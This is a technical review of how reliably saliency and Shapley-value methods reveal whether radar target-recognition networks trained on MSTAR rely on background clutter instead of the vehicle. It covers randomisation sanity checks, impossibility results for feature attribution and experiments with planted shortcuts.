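Networks trained on the same images can differ in how much they use the background. Belloni and colleagues found in their masking experiment that hiding the clutter reduced accuracy almost as much as hiding the target. They also trained two versions of their AlexNet, one with vehicles shifted at random within the chip and one without these shifts. They rotated and centred the test chips so that all vehicles lay in the same position, moved an 11 × 11 pixel black square across them, and counted how many chips of a class the network still recognised at each position of the square.

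The version trained with shifts reached 98.47%. For the 2S1, an artillery vehicle, the most important area was the rear centre, which is usually the tallest part. The version trained without shifts reached 95.12% and seemed to rely more on the background than on the target for the 2S1 and three other classes. Even the version trained with shifts seemed to depend mainly on the background for the BTR-70 and the BRDM-2, another armoured vehicle.

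In the same maps, the network trained with shifts had no critical area for the ZIL truck. Belloni and colleagues suggest that the cues may have been redundant, with features in several places each enough for a correct answer, so hiding one of them changed nothing.

Small changes in design may have a similar effect. *Studying the Effects of Self-Attention on SAR Automatic Target Recognition* compared a plain ResNet-18 with versions that had attention modules, which multiply the feature maps by learned weights to make some patterns or places count more. Over three runs, the plain network's accuracy averaged 97.26% and the best attention version's 97.66%. In Grad-CAM maps of four chips, the plain network seemed to use areas outside the vehicle or only parts of it, while the attention versions' maps covered the whole vehicle and a little of the clutter.

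The paper concludes that attention makes a network learn from the vehicle. Four maps judged by eye are weak evidence for this, especially when each grid cell spans most of a vehicle's length. But they show how two networks with nearly the same accuracy could lead researchers to opposite conclusions about clutter.

Image preparation also matters. Li and colleagues note that the official tool for converting MSTAR files to JPEG strengthens the contrast, and that this made A-ConvNet, a small network designed for SAR, use clutter less. Cropping could have a larger effect, because a tight crop removes most of the clutter before training begins. Differences in network, augmentation and image preparation could therefore explain the disagreement between the 2018 and 2022 studies even if the maps contain no errors. Separating these explanations from errors in the maps would require running the same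 region control on both networks.

### Nine methods and six networks

In *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning* (2024), Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories applied nine attribution methods to six networks and calculated the results over 400 chips. They used SAMPLE, a dataset of ten military vehicles with simulated images for training and real radar images for testing. The networks' test accuracy ranged from 87.3% to 94.0%.

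High scores mostly fell near the vehicle, and occlusion maps were the cleanest. This agrees more with Panati and colleagues than with Heiligers and Huizing, but the training data were very different. Learning to recognise simulated ground would help a network little on real chips unless the simulation reproduced the differences between the real patches of ground. Vehicle-centred maps on SAMPLE therefore do not show what a network trained on real MSTAR chips uses.

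Bauer and colleagues also checked the maps for faithfulness. They altered sets of pixels and measured how well each set's total attribution predicted the change in the network's output. The ranking of the networks depended on the attribution method. MnasNet, a small network, had some of the least faithful maps under most methods but did much better under Input×Gradient, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness. All six networks appeared to have faithful maps under feature ablation, which replaces small blocks of the image one at a time, whereas plain gradients scored poorly for every network. Bauer and colleagues found no method that was clearly best for every SAR network and recommend using several.

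Using several methods helps only if someone can decide between them when they disagree. The choice of regions to measure also matters. Bauer and colleagues compared attribution on the vehicle with attribution on its shadow and concluded that VGG16, their largest network, used the vehicle more heavily than MnasNet did. They did not measure clutter separately, so the comparison does not address the background shortcut. They also warn that a map can be valid even if it highlights areas an expert would not expect, so they do not treat concentration on the target as a test of faithfulness.

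Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that methods with a black baseline attribute almost no influence to shadows. They suggest three alternatives, including Input×Gradient, but Input×Gradient multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, so it also attributes almost no influence to shadows unless earlier processing has shifted those values.

### Shapley values for whole regions

To find out how much a network uses clutter, one can skip the pixels and score the target, shadow and clutter as three whole regions. Li and colleagues argue that earlier studies, which scored individual pixels, could not measure the overall effect of a region. They used Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games and divide a result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the regions. For a set N of n regions, the Shapley value of region i is

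φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of regions that does not contain i, including the empty set. Here |S| is the number of regions in S, and v(S) is the result when only those regions are visible. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the regions in S come before i. The second is the gain from adding region i to S. The Shapley value is therefore the average gain from adding a region, taken over all orders of revealing the regions.

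Belloni and colleagues did not calculate Shapley values. The worked example below does so using the accuracies they published and one figure they did not report, the accuracy with all three regions hidden. That accuracy would be about 10%, because a network gives the same answer to every completely black chip and so would be right for only one of the ten similarly sized classes.

Three regions can appear in six orders. The target comes first in two of them and last in two, and in the other two it follows either the shadow or the clutter. With the accuracies in per cent, the three values are

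φ(target) = ⅓(34 − 10) + ⅙(33 − 16) + ⅙(65 − 23) + ⅓(98 − 27) = 41.5

φ(clutter) = ⅓(23 − 10) + ⅙(65 − 34) + ⅙(27 − 16) + ⅓(98 − 33) = 33.0

φ(shadow) = ⅓(16 − 10) + ⅙(33 − 34) + ⅙(27 − 23) + ⅓(98 − 65) = 13.5

The contributions add up to 88 points, the whole rise from 10% to 98%. By this measure the clutter contributes 33 points and the vehicle 41.5, which is hard to reconcile with a general claim that clutter plays no role in MSTAR recognition. The claim could still be true of the network that Panati and colleagues trained.

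The average also hides large differences between classes. The same calculation for the BTR-70 and the ZSU needs a starting value of 0%, which is plausible because the network seems to classify mostly black chips as D7.

| Chips | Target | Clutter | Shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten classes | 41.5 | 33.0 | 13.5 |
| BTR-70 | 30.8 | 74.8 | −5.7 |
| ZSU | 91.8 | −3.2 | 10.3 |

The clutter receives more than twice as much credit as the vehicle for the BTR-70. Its credit is slightly negative for the ZSU, because adding the clutter to the bare vehicle lowered accuracy from 99% to 72%.

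### Redundant cues and cues that work together

Shapley values give credit to redundant cues, but hiding one region at a time does not. Suppose a network's score is the larger of two numbers, one for the target and one for the clutter, and each is 1 when its region is visible and 0 when it is hidden. Hiding either region alone leaves the score at 1, so neither gets credit. Shapley values instead average what each region adds over both orders of revealing them. The first region revealed raises the score from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of ½.

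If a network's score is the smaller of the two numbers, the first cue added contributes nothing and the second contributes 1, so averaging over both orders again gives each cue a Shapley value of ½. The Shapley values therefore don't distinguish the two networks, although only the one that takes the larger number would still recognise the tank on a new piece of ground.

A second quantity, the interaction, reveals it. For two cues it is

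v(both) − v(target alone) − v(clutter alone) + v(neither)

The result is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the network that takes the larger number and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for the other. A negative interaction means the cues can replace each other, and a positive one means they add more together than the sum of what each adds alone.

Applied to real experiments, the interaction separates two results that otherwise look alike. If guessing gives 10%, Shaya's scores for the vehicle square (98.5%), the rest of the chip (74.9%) and the whole chip (99.1%) give the background a Shapley value of 32.8 points, almost the same as the 33.0 for clutter in the experiment of Belloni and colleagues. But the interaction in Shaya's experiment is 99.1 − 98.5 − 74.9 + 10 = −64.3. In the experiment of Belloni and colleagues, the interaction between target and clutter is +18 with the shadow hidden and +54 with it visible,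 an average of +36. (Neither paper contains these calculations.)

The signs are most likely opposite because Shaya retrained a network for each kind of chip, whereas Belloni and colleagues did not retrain theirs. If the black areas disrupted their network's classification, accuracy would fall for both the target alone and the clutter alone, and the two regions would appear to contribute more together than separately. A positive interaction could therefore come partly from unfamiliar images and only partly from how the network combines its cues.

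### Clutter shares in eight networks

Li and colleagues measured Shapley values for eight networks. They used the score for the correct class in place of accuracy and filled hidden regions with random noise. Because a region's value can be negative, they divided each value by the sum of the absolute values to get its share. The table lists the networks from smallest to largest and gives the interaction between clutter and target in units of the class score.

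| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clutter (%) | Target (%) | Shadow (%) | Clutter–target interaction | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 0.3 | 35.9 | 44.5 | 19.6 | 4.48 | 95.7 |
| AM-CNN | 2.6 | 27.1 | 53.2 | 19.7 | 3.86 | 97.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 4.0 | 31.0 | 40.8 | 28.2 | 3.05 | 92.8 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 6.5 | 33.3 | 38.2 | 28.6 | 3.29 | 93.1 |
| MVGGNet | 16.8 | 34.2 | 33.0 | 32.8 | 4.16 | 95.8 |
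| ResNet34 | 21.3 | 39.4 | 34.5 | 26.1 | 3.06 | 95.8 |
| ResNet50 | 23.5 | 37.8 | 36.5 | 25.7 | 2.78 | 98.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 27.8 | 49.7 | 27.4 | 23.0 | 2.11 | 98.2 |

Clutter's share ranged from 27% to 50% across the networks and exceeded the vehicle's share in the four largest. Test accuracy did not indicate clutter share, since AM-CNN and ConvNeXt-Tiny differ by only one percentage point in accuracy but by more than 22 points in clutter share. A network in which clutter plays no role would be an outlier in this group, and its developers would need more than heat maps to show that clutter has no effect.

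The interaction between clutter and target was positive in every network, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the networks combine the two. But noise, like the black masks, is an unfamiliar filling, so the same doubt applies here.

In a result similar to the BTR-70 case, the target region had a negative value in A-ConvNet for the four classes whose vehicles were least bright compared with the ground. Replacing the vehicle with noise helped the network recognise those classes. Li and colleagues also tracked A-ConvNet during training and found that the clutter's share rose early, so the network learned background differences before making full use of the vehicle.

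To randomise the signal-to-clutter ratio (SCR), Li and colleagues drew a new ratio SCR′ for each chip between 11 and 14 decibels and multiplied the clutter by

α = 10^((SCR − SCR′)/20)

For a chip whose ratio changes from 8 to 12 decibels, α is about 0.63, so the ground becomes 37% darker and the vehicle stays the same. Every clutter pixel changes by the same factor, so the ground keeps its spatial pattern, and the larger networks could still rely on that texture. The fall in the clutter's share after this change is better evidence than a correlation between ground brightness and class, because it shows that removing the cue changes what the networks use.

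Li and colleagues suggest that larger networks can memorise more of this texture. However, the larger networks started from weights learned on photographs and the smaller ones did not, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. In ConvNeXt-Tiny, the largest network, these weights raised test accuracy from 55% to 98% and reduced the use of clutter, so it would have depended on the background even more without them.

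### Keeping the altered images realistic

In *Manifold-Based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that ordinary Shapley methods can give misleading explanations because they rely on altered images unlike any real chip. They trained an image generator on MSTAR to produce a whole chip from a short list of numbers, and calculated Shapley values for those numbers instead of the pixels. Changing one number yields another plausible chip. They then used gradients to transfer the credit back to the pixels, and combined the result with an ordinary SHAP map to make the final map, Fusion-Shap. They say that shadows and interference spots, as well as the target, influence the network's output.

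The generator's realistic images create a new difficulty for a reviewer who wants to separate vehicle from background, because the generator learns which chips are plausible from the same biased data. If every BTR-70 stood on one patch of grass, a plausible BTR-70 chip includes that grass, and changing one of the generator's numbers may alter the vehicle and the grass together. Black masks separate the two regions but produce strange images.

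In the evaluation by Hu and colleagues, human ratings and a numerical test also ranked Fusion-Shap and Grad-CAM in opposite order. People rated Fusion-Shap highest for the validity of its explanations, at 5.95 out of 10, and Grad-CAM lowest, at 1.00. But Grad-CAM had the lowest infidelity, an error measure that compares a map with the actual changes in the network's output. Its infidelity was 0.0000035, against 0.000071 for Fusion-Shap, although the paper's text describes Fusion-Shap as the best on this measure. Infidelity can depend on the scale of a map, so these numbers do not prove that Grad-CAM was more faithful.

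### Useful information outside the vehicle's outline

Even if a saliency map is faithful, highlighted pixels outside the vehicle do not prove that the network uses a shortcut. The shadow and multipath echoes depend on the vehicle's shape, so they would still appear if the vehicle were in another field, though rough ground might change their form.

These cues are hard to measure by masking. Painting a shadow black does not hide its outline, because the surrounding clutter is brighter. When Belloni and colleagues blacked out only the shadow, recognition of the BRDM-2 fell from 99% to 13% even though the shadow's shape was still visible, so losing the shape cannot explain the drop. The network may have depended on faint echoes within the shadow region, possibly including multipath, or the perfectly flat black may have disrupted it. Masks that follow the vehicle's outline leave a vehicle-shaped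 hole in the clutter, so a score for clutter alone can include information about the target. Shaya's square masks avoid this because they are the same size for every vehicle.

Radar geometry can help interpret the maps. Shadows fall on the side of the vehicle facing away from the radar, and late echoes also appear farther from the radar than the parts that caused them, so highlighted pixels there could be legitimate. On the side facing the radar, the main effect is layover, which at a depression angle of 15° moves the top of a three-metre vehicle by less than a metre. If a map repeatedly highlights ground several metres in front of the vehicle on that side, or near that edge of the chip, there are few legitimate explanations.

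Even specialists may be unable to tell from a map whether a network is using the target or the background on the side of the vehicle away from the radar. Belloni and colleagues repeated their analysis on radar images of three scale-model vehicles, taken in a laboratory with different backgrounds for training and testing. The network trained without augmentation used parts of the background for some viewing directions, but the researchers could not tell whether it had learned a correlation with the background or was using multipath echoes from the vehicle.

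## Tests that randomise the network

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if an attribution method produces the same map for it as for a trained network, the map cannot show what the trained network learned. A reviewer can then reject the method without knowing what the correct map would look like. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) presents two tests based on this idea. One randomises the network's weights, and the other shuffles the training labels.

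### Random weights and shuffled labels

The weight test starts with the map for the trained network. The software then gives random weights to the last layer, which computes the class scores, and makes the map again. It repeats this for each earlier layer in turn until no learned weights remain. On Inception v3, a large network for classifying photographs, Adebayo and colleagues did this in 17 steps. They also randomised one layer at a time and kept the others intact, to see which layers a map depended on.

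For the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of them. The shuffled labels had no connection with the images, so the network could only memorise them, and it did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. The images were small greyscale pictures of clothing and handwritten digits (the digits come from MNIST, a dataset unrelated to MSTAR).

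They used several measures of how similar two maps were. They calculated rank correlation both with and without the sign of each score. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of the maps, and HOG correlation, which compares the directions of the edges in them.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation computes gradients but discards negative values on the way back through the network. It failed the weight test because its maps hardly changed, however many layers were randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation, failed too.

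Integrated gradients and Input×Gradient maps of a bird still showed its outline after several blocks of Inception v3 had been given random weights. The rank correlation between the absolute scores in these maps and the originals also showed this resemblance, but the correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The large scores stayed in the same places, but their signs, which indicate whether a pixel counts for or against the class, became arbitrary. If a display shows only the size of the scores, a reviewer could mistake a map from a random network for a real explanation.

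### Maps that resemble edge detection

Adebayo and colleagues also compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Some of the maps, especially those from guided backpropagation, looked very similar to the edge detector's output. An edge detector outlines whatever is in the picture, so people can easily take a similar outline in a saliency map as evidence that the network recognised the object.

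A small network shows how edges can appear in a saliency map. It applies one 3 × 3 filter at every position in the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient of this sum at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering the pixel gave a positive result. In an area of uniform brightness, the filter gives the same result at every position, so all the pixels have the same gradient. At an edge, some positions change between positive and negative, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter is random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks but do not prove it.

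### How the task affects the result

A method can also fail the weight test because of the images. In a picture of one digit on an empty background, the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. An accurate map for a random network would look much the same, because that network also responds mostly to the digit when nothing else is in the picture. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the test cannot use such images to distinguish a method that ignores the network from one that describes both networks correctly.

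Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network's maps should differ from a random network's. In one, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. A random network should respond to both photographs, and a trained one mainly to the one that determines the label. Both guided backpropagation maps and plain gradient maps showed this difference, so the test gave no reason to prefer either method. They compared only these two methods and judged the maps from examples. Their result shows that guided backpropagation can depend on the network, but not how reliably it does.

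An MSTAR chip has one vehicle in the middle, so it is more like the single digit than the pair of photographs. If a map of such a chip changes little when the network is randomised, the method may not depend on the network, or the random network may respond to the brightest object. Chips with two vehicles, only one of which determines the label, would help to distinguish these possibilities. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the tests to networks that locate objects as well as naming them, and reported that explanations for one of these, EfficientDet-D0, passed.

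### Noise and surviving layers

Methods that do badly in the weight test can do well in others. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, took the 30 regions with the highest attribution in each photograph, replaced them one after another with a blurred copy, and measured how far the class score fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) clearly beat plain gradients, Input×Gradient and integrated gradients. LRP passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer.

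Binder and colleagues acknowledge that blurring is an imperfect standard, because the result depends on how one alters the image. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), sponsored by the US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence, investigated such scores separately. Still, the two tests disagreed enough to need an explanation, and Binder and colleagues offer two.

The first is noise. For matching patches A and B of two maps, SSIM contains the factor

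(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances within the patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and the factor is close to zero, which the weight test counts as a large change. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh noise every time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, and some of their success in the test may have come from this.

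The other explanation is that randomising from the top leaves the early layers intact. The network computes g(φ(x)), where φ is the layers that keep their learned weights and g is the later ones. If the output of φ does not depend on a pixel, the output of g cannot depend on it either, whatever weights g has, so a faithful map should assign that pixel no attribution before or after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues randomised everything after layer 12 of VGG-16, the LRP maps still highlighted the outline of a fish and left the surface of a lake dark.

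Strong signals also tend to survive. Suppose that a neuron with random weights receives two equally large groups of inputs, and that every input in the first group is at least K times as strong as any in the second. If the first group's contribution is positive, the probability that the second group's contribution matches or exceeds it is at most

½ − arctan(K)/π

which is about 8% for K = 4. A region that produces strong activations in the early layers is therefore likely to dominate the output even when the layers above are random. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer. In one of these, ResNet-34, randomising a single layer could leave the class scores closely correlated with the original ones, and a faithful map should then hardly change.

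Binder and several co-authors had earlier helped to develop LRP, one of the methods that scored poorly, so they had an interest in criticising the test. But their point about noise follows directly from the formula. They accept that a map should change when the network's behaviour does, and they recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

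### Revised tests and recent use

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the weight test. One revision averages the maps over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them. This made gradient methods look worse, as expected, but the largest gap in SSIM between methods on VGG-16 fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34.

Their other revision avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the attribution scores into a histogram and calculates its entropy ξ, which is low if most pixels have similar scores and high if the scores spread evenly over many values. The result of the test is

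q = (ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

A positive value means the map became more disordered once the whole network was random. Guided backpropagation ranked above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, reversing the order in the original test. In some settings Grad-CAM ranked slightly below a map of random numbers. Hedström and colleagues found that every method's maps changed to some degree, so all the methods, including guided backpropagation, pass a simple yes-or-no test. The entropy measure has its own weakness, because a histogram does not record where the scores are. The value of q could still be zero if every highlight moved from the vehicle to the ground.

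Researchers have kept using the original test during this dispute. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises from the top down, as Adebayo and colleagues did, and takes low similarity between the maps before and after as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) randomises in both directions. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the criticisms and uses the test only as a complementary check. One of its methods, SplitLRP, produced almost identical maps (a rank correlation of about 1.00) after the last three layers of VGG16 were randomised. All the convolutional layers were intact, so this is weak evidence that SplitLRP's maps do not depend on the network's weights.

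Two papers report several measures side by side. *Playing the network backward* (2026) tests LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that scores patches of the image. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests RISE and a network that produces a map as part of its computation. Their results show how much the conclusion about a method can depend on the measure, as it already did for Grad-CAM and integrated gradients in 2018.

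| Map | Measure on which it stays similar | Evidence that it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on Inception v3 (Adebayo and colleagues) | SSIM, on which it is close to guided backpropagation | The maps visibly respond to random weights |
| Integrated gradients (Adebayo and colleagues) | Rank correlation without signs | Rank correlation with signs falls to about zero |
| LIME and KernelSHAP (*Playing the network backward*) | HOG correlation of about 0.86 | Rank correlation is low |
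| Built-in map (*qZACH-ViT*) | Cosine similarity of 0.963 | The top 10% of patches overlap by 0.109, against 0.10 by chance |
| RISE (*qZACH-ViT*) | Cosine similarity close to 1 | The ranking and the top patches change |

LIME and KernelSHAP score patches that are drawn from the image alone, so the patch borders appear in the map whatever the network's weights are. Smooth maps with no negative values have a high cosine similarity almost automatically. A reviewer who receives only one similarity figure should therefore ask for a measure of whether the same regions still rank highest after randomisation.

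*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the checks as necessary but not sufficient. Plain gradients, for example, pass because they change when the weights change, but they still miss a cue whose effect has levelled off. The weight test also compares a trained network with a random one, whereas a reviewer needs to distinguish a trained network that recognises the vehicle from one that recognises the field.

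### Bright vehicles in radar images

In a typical MSTAR chip, the vehicle is at the centre and much brighter than the ground. A routine that marks bright pixels would highlight the vehicle without using a network, and so would one that marks the same central patch in every chip. The bright-pixel routine is the natural radar equivalent of the edge detector. A map that merely covers the vehicle does no better than either routine.

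Some attribution methods multiply gradients by pixel brightness, so a bright object can stand out in their maps even when the network is random. For example, if a random network's gradients are noise of the same average size everywhere, Input×Gradient gives a vehicle four times as bright as the ground four times as much attribution per pixel on average, although the network cannot recognise anything. Integrated gradients with a black baseline includes the same multiplication.

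Several methods designed for SAR deliberately use the input image. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* explains that Grad-CAM weights feature maps by gradients, whereas Self-Matching CAM matches feature maps with the input image. Later versions, such as SC-SM CAM, reduce the computation. That paper's newer method, MS-CAM, keeps the matching and weights both whole feature maps and their individual cells.

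A simplified version of self-matching shows what could happen with a random network. Let X be the chip, shrunk to the size of the feature maps A₁, A₂, …, and let the weight of each feature map be its match with the chip, wₖ = Σⱼ Xⱼ Aₖ(j). If the feature maps contain independent random numbers with mean zero and variance s², the average result for cell i over K feature maps is

E[Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i)] = K s² Xᵢ

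This is the chip itself, multiplied by a constant. Each feature map is noise, but those that resemble the chip get positive weights and those that resemble its negative get negative weights, so the vehicle reappears in the sum. On an 8 × 8 grid with 256 of these maps, and a vehicle four times as bright as the ground, the cells on the vehicle would average four times the value of the others, with a random scatter of about a fifth. The published methods use more elaborate weights, and the feature maps of a real random network are not independent noise, so the effect could be weaker or stronger. Running the method on a SAR network with random weights would measure the effect.

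C-RISE, a radar version of RISE, groups similar random masks into clusters before combining them. It does not need access to feature maps, but the RISE results in *qZACH-ViT* are a reason to test it with a ranking measure as well as an overall similarity score. Better concentration on the target would not show that explanations from C-RISE or the self-matching methods reflect the network, since a plain brightness map also concentrates on the target. Evaluators could include the brightness map in the comparison as if it were another attribution method. If it scores as well as the others, the evaluation is measuring a property of the chip, not the network.

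Results from shuffling the labels of MSTAR would be harder to interpret. A network could memorise the 2,747 chips from the pattern of bright points on each vehicle, because this pattern changes with the viewing direction. A faithful map would then highlight the vehicle whether the network was trained on shuffled or true labels, and the method would appear to fail the test. One could check for this by masking the vehicle and seeing whether the network still gives the memorised labels.

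### The impossibility theorem

Randomisation tests examine one method at a time. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit for every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the score for the image minus the score for the baseline, averaged if the baseline contains several images. A method is linear if, when the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the same attribution as it would if its own function were the whole network.

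Suppose a network's output is the sum of one number for the target and another, c(b), for clutter of brightness b. By linearity, the clutter's attribution depends only on c. By completeness, it equals c(b) − c(0) if the baseline is black, so it depends only on the values of c at 0 and b. The following table applies this to three possible networks and a chip with b = 2.

| Clutter's contribution c(b) | Attribution | If the clutter becomes slightly brighter |
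|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily as b/2 | 1 | The score rises |
| Rises to 1 at b = 1, then stays flat | 1 | The score stays the same |
| Rises to 1 at b = 1, then falls as 2 − b | 0 | The score falls |

The first two networks get the same attribution, although only one of them responds to the change. The last network responds more strongly than the first but gets an attribution of zero, which a reviewer might take to mean that clutter is irrelevant.

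The theorem extends this to networks in general. A user chooses an image, a feature and a range around the feature's current value, and wants to know which of two behaviours the network has within that range, such as responding to the feature or ignoring it. The theorem needs two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the range, and a black baseline usually does. The set of possible networks must also be rich enough to combine either behaviour inside the range with simple straight-line pieces outside it, which ordinary ReLU networks can do. Then any rule that uses only the attributions satisfies

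sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Here sensitivity is the probability of detecting a response that exists, and specificity is the probability of correctly reporting that there is none. Each is the value for the network where it is lowest. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and no rule can guarantee a better combination. The proof constructs two networks that differ in the behaviour the user wants to test but receive the same attribution.

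Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether networks produced by ordinary training are easier to explain than the least favourable ones. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, changed individual features by up to 10% of their range, and recorded which changes affected the output most. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but were also close to guessing on the three image datasets. The image experiments treated each pixel as a feature, so they provide less evidence about whole regions of clutter, although the theorem also covers groups of features.

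A later paper, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), proves a limit on ranking features that occur together, as vehicle and ground do in MSTAR. Equally good models can rely on such correlated features to different degrees, so no ranking can at once order every feature, be faithful to each model, and be the same for all models.

Bilodeau and colleagues leave several possibilities open. Plain gradients show how a network responds to sufficiently small changes, and all the common methods describe a purely linear network correctly. The theorem also does not apply if the range in question contains the entire baseline. This exception matters for radar. A reviewer may want to know what happens when any other ground in the collection replaces the ground in a chip, and could use those same grounds as the SHAP baseline. The theorem neither rules out nor guarantees a useful answer in this case, and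 Shapley values alone would still not separate redundant cues from cues that work together.

Running the network repeatedly on altered images is more dependable. For a single feature, Bilodeau and colleagues show that n runs can achieve perfect specificity and a sensitivity of

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the size of the range, ε is the smallest response that matters and L limits how fast the score can change. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, five runs detect a response with a probability of 92%. For ten pixels together the number is roughly 20,000, and it grows exponentially as more pixels are added. An MSTAR chip has more than 14,000 pixels outside the vehicle, so nobody could search all their combinations. A reviewer can instead replace the whole background with real ground from another class, which takes one run per chip.

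## Experiments with planted shortcuts

Randomisation tests don't show whether a map would reveal that a trained network has learned the wrong cue. Experimenters can test this by planting a shortcut, which means adding an artificial cue to the training images of one class. They check that the network relies on the cue, then see whether the map shows it. Because they chose the cue, they know what a correct map should look like.

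In *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used planted shortcuts to test whether explanations help people who do not know which cue to look for. They imagine an engineer who receives a trained network for detecting arthritis in knee radiographs and does not know that the network responds to a hospital tag on some of the images.

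### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo and colleagues trained networks for three tasks: sorting hand radiographs into five bone-age categories, grading arthritis in knee radiographs, and identifying ten breeds of dog. They planted three cues: a tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background, which they classify as non-visible. They paired each cue with a single class. In the bone-age task, for example, the tag appeared on the training images of children before puberty.

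A network may ignore a planted cue, so they measured its reliance with a spurious score. They took images that the network f did not assign to the cue's class j, added the cue, and counted how many the network now assigned to that class:

score = P( f(x with cue) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j )

If adding the tag moves 90 of 100 hand radiographs into the pre-puberty class, the score is 0.9. A network counted as spurious if its score was above 0.85, and as clean if its score stayed below 0.1 for every cue and every class. These thresholds leave out the networks in between, including those that use a cue only some of the time, which are probably harder to recognise from their maps.

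Computing the spurious score doesn't require a saliency map. Anyone who suspects that a network relies on a cue can add it to images and see how the outputs change, even without access to the network's internals. Saliency maps are therefore most valuable for finding cues that nobody has thought to test.

### Known cues, unknown cues and false alarms

Adebayo and colleagues used the structural similarity index (SSIM) to compare maps, as in the 2018 sanity checks. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives their bone-age results for the tag.

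| Measure | Maps compared | Plain gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | Spurious network on a tagged image, and an ideal map that marks only the tag | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Unknown cue | Spurious network and clean network, both on an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | Spurious network and clean network, both on a tagged image | 0.51 | 0.68 |

A high value is good only for the known cue. The values of 0.65 and 0.81 mean that both methods marked the tag when it was in the image and the network relied on it, and that guided backpropagation marked it more cleanly.

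The measure for unknown cues covers the case of a reviewer who has only untagged images. For guided backpropagation, the 0.75 means that the spurious network's maps looked much like those of a clean network, so they would give the reviewer no reason for suspicion. The 0.37 for plain gradients is harder to interpret. The maps differed considerably, but gradient maps are noisy and unrelated noise has a low SSIM, so two clean networks with different starting weights might differ just as much. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that neither method reveals an unknown tag. For plain gradients, a comparison between two clean networks would make that conclusion firmer.

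In the false-alarm test, the clean network ignored the tag, so its map should have looked unlike the spurious network's. Instead, the maps were moderately similar, with values of 0.51 and 0.68. Adebayo and colleagues also compared each network's map with the ideal map for the tag. For plain gradients, the similarity was 0.56 for the clean network and only slightly higher, 0.65, for the spurious one. With dog photographs the order was reversed, with 0.76 for the clean network and 0.71 for the spurious one. A reviewer who saw a bright tag in either map would have learned very little about whether the network used it.

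The study also tested two other kinds of explanation. For TCAV, a concept method, the user supplies example images of a concept, such as the tag or the wrist, and the method measures how strongly a class score responds to that concept. TCAV detected the tag and the stripe when the user tested for them, but scores for other concepts did not reveal these shortcuts. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on the network's loss for one test image. If the test image has a tag and the network relies on it, tagged images rise in the ranking. With both methods, the user must already suspect the tag to run the right test.

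### Blurred backgrounds and radar clutter

Even the known-cue measure was low for the blur. On the bone-age task, it was 0.21 for plain gradients and 0.13 for guided backpropagation, although the networks relied on the blur as heavily as others had relied on the tag. TCAV also failed to detect the blur.

The blur figures should be read with some caution. Another table in the paper's appendix gives values from 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on the same task, and the two sets cannot both be right. The ideal map is also questionable. It marks the whole blurred region, but a network could recognise blur from a few softened edges. An accurate map would then highlight only those edges and score badly.

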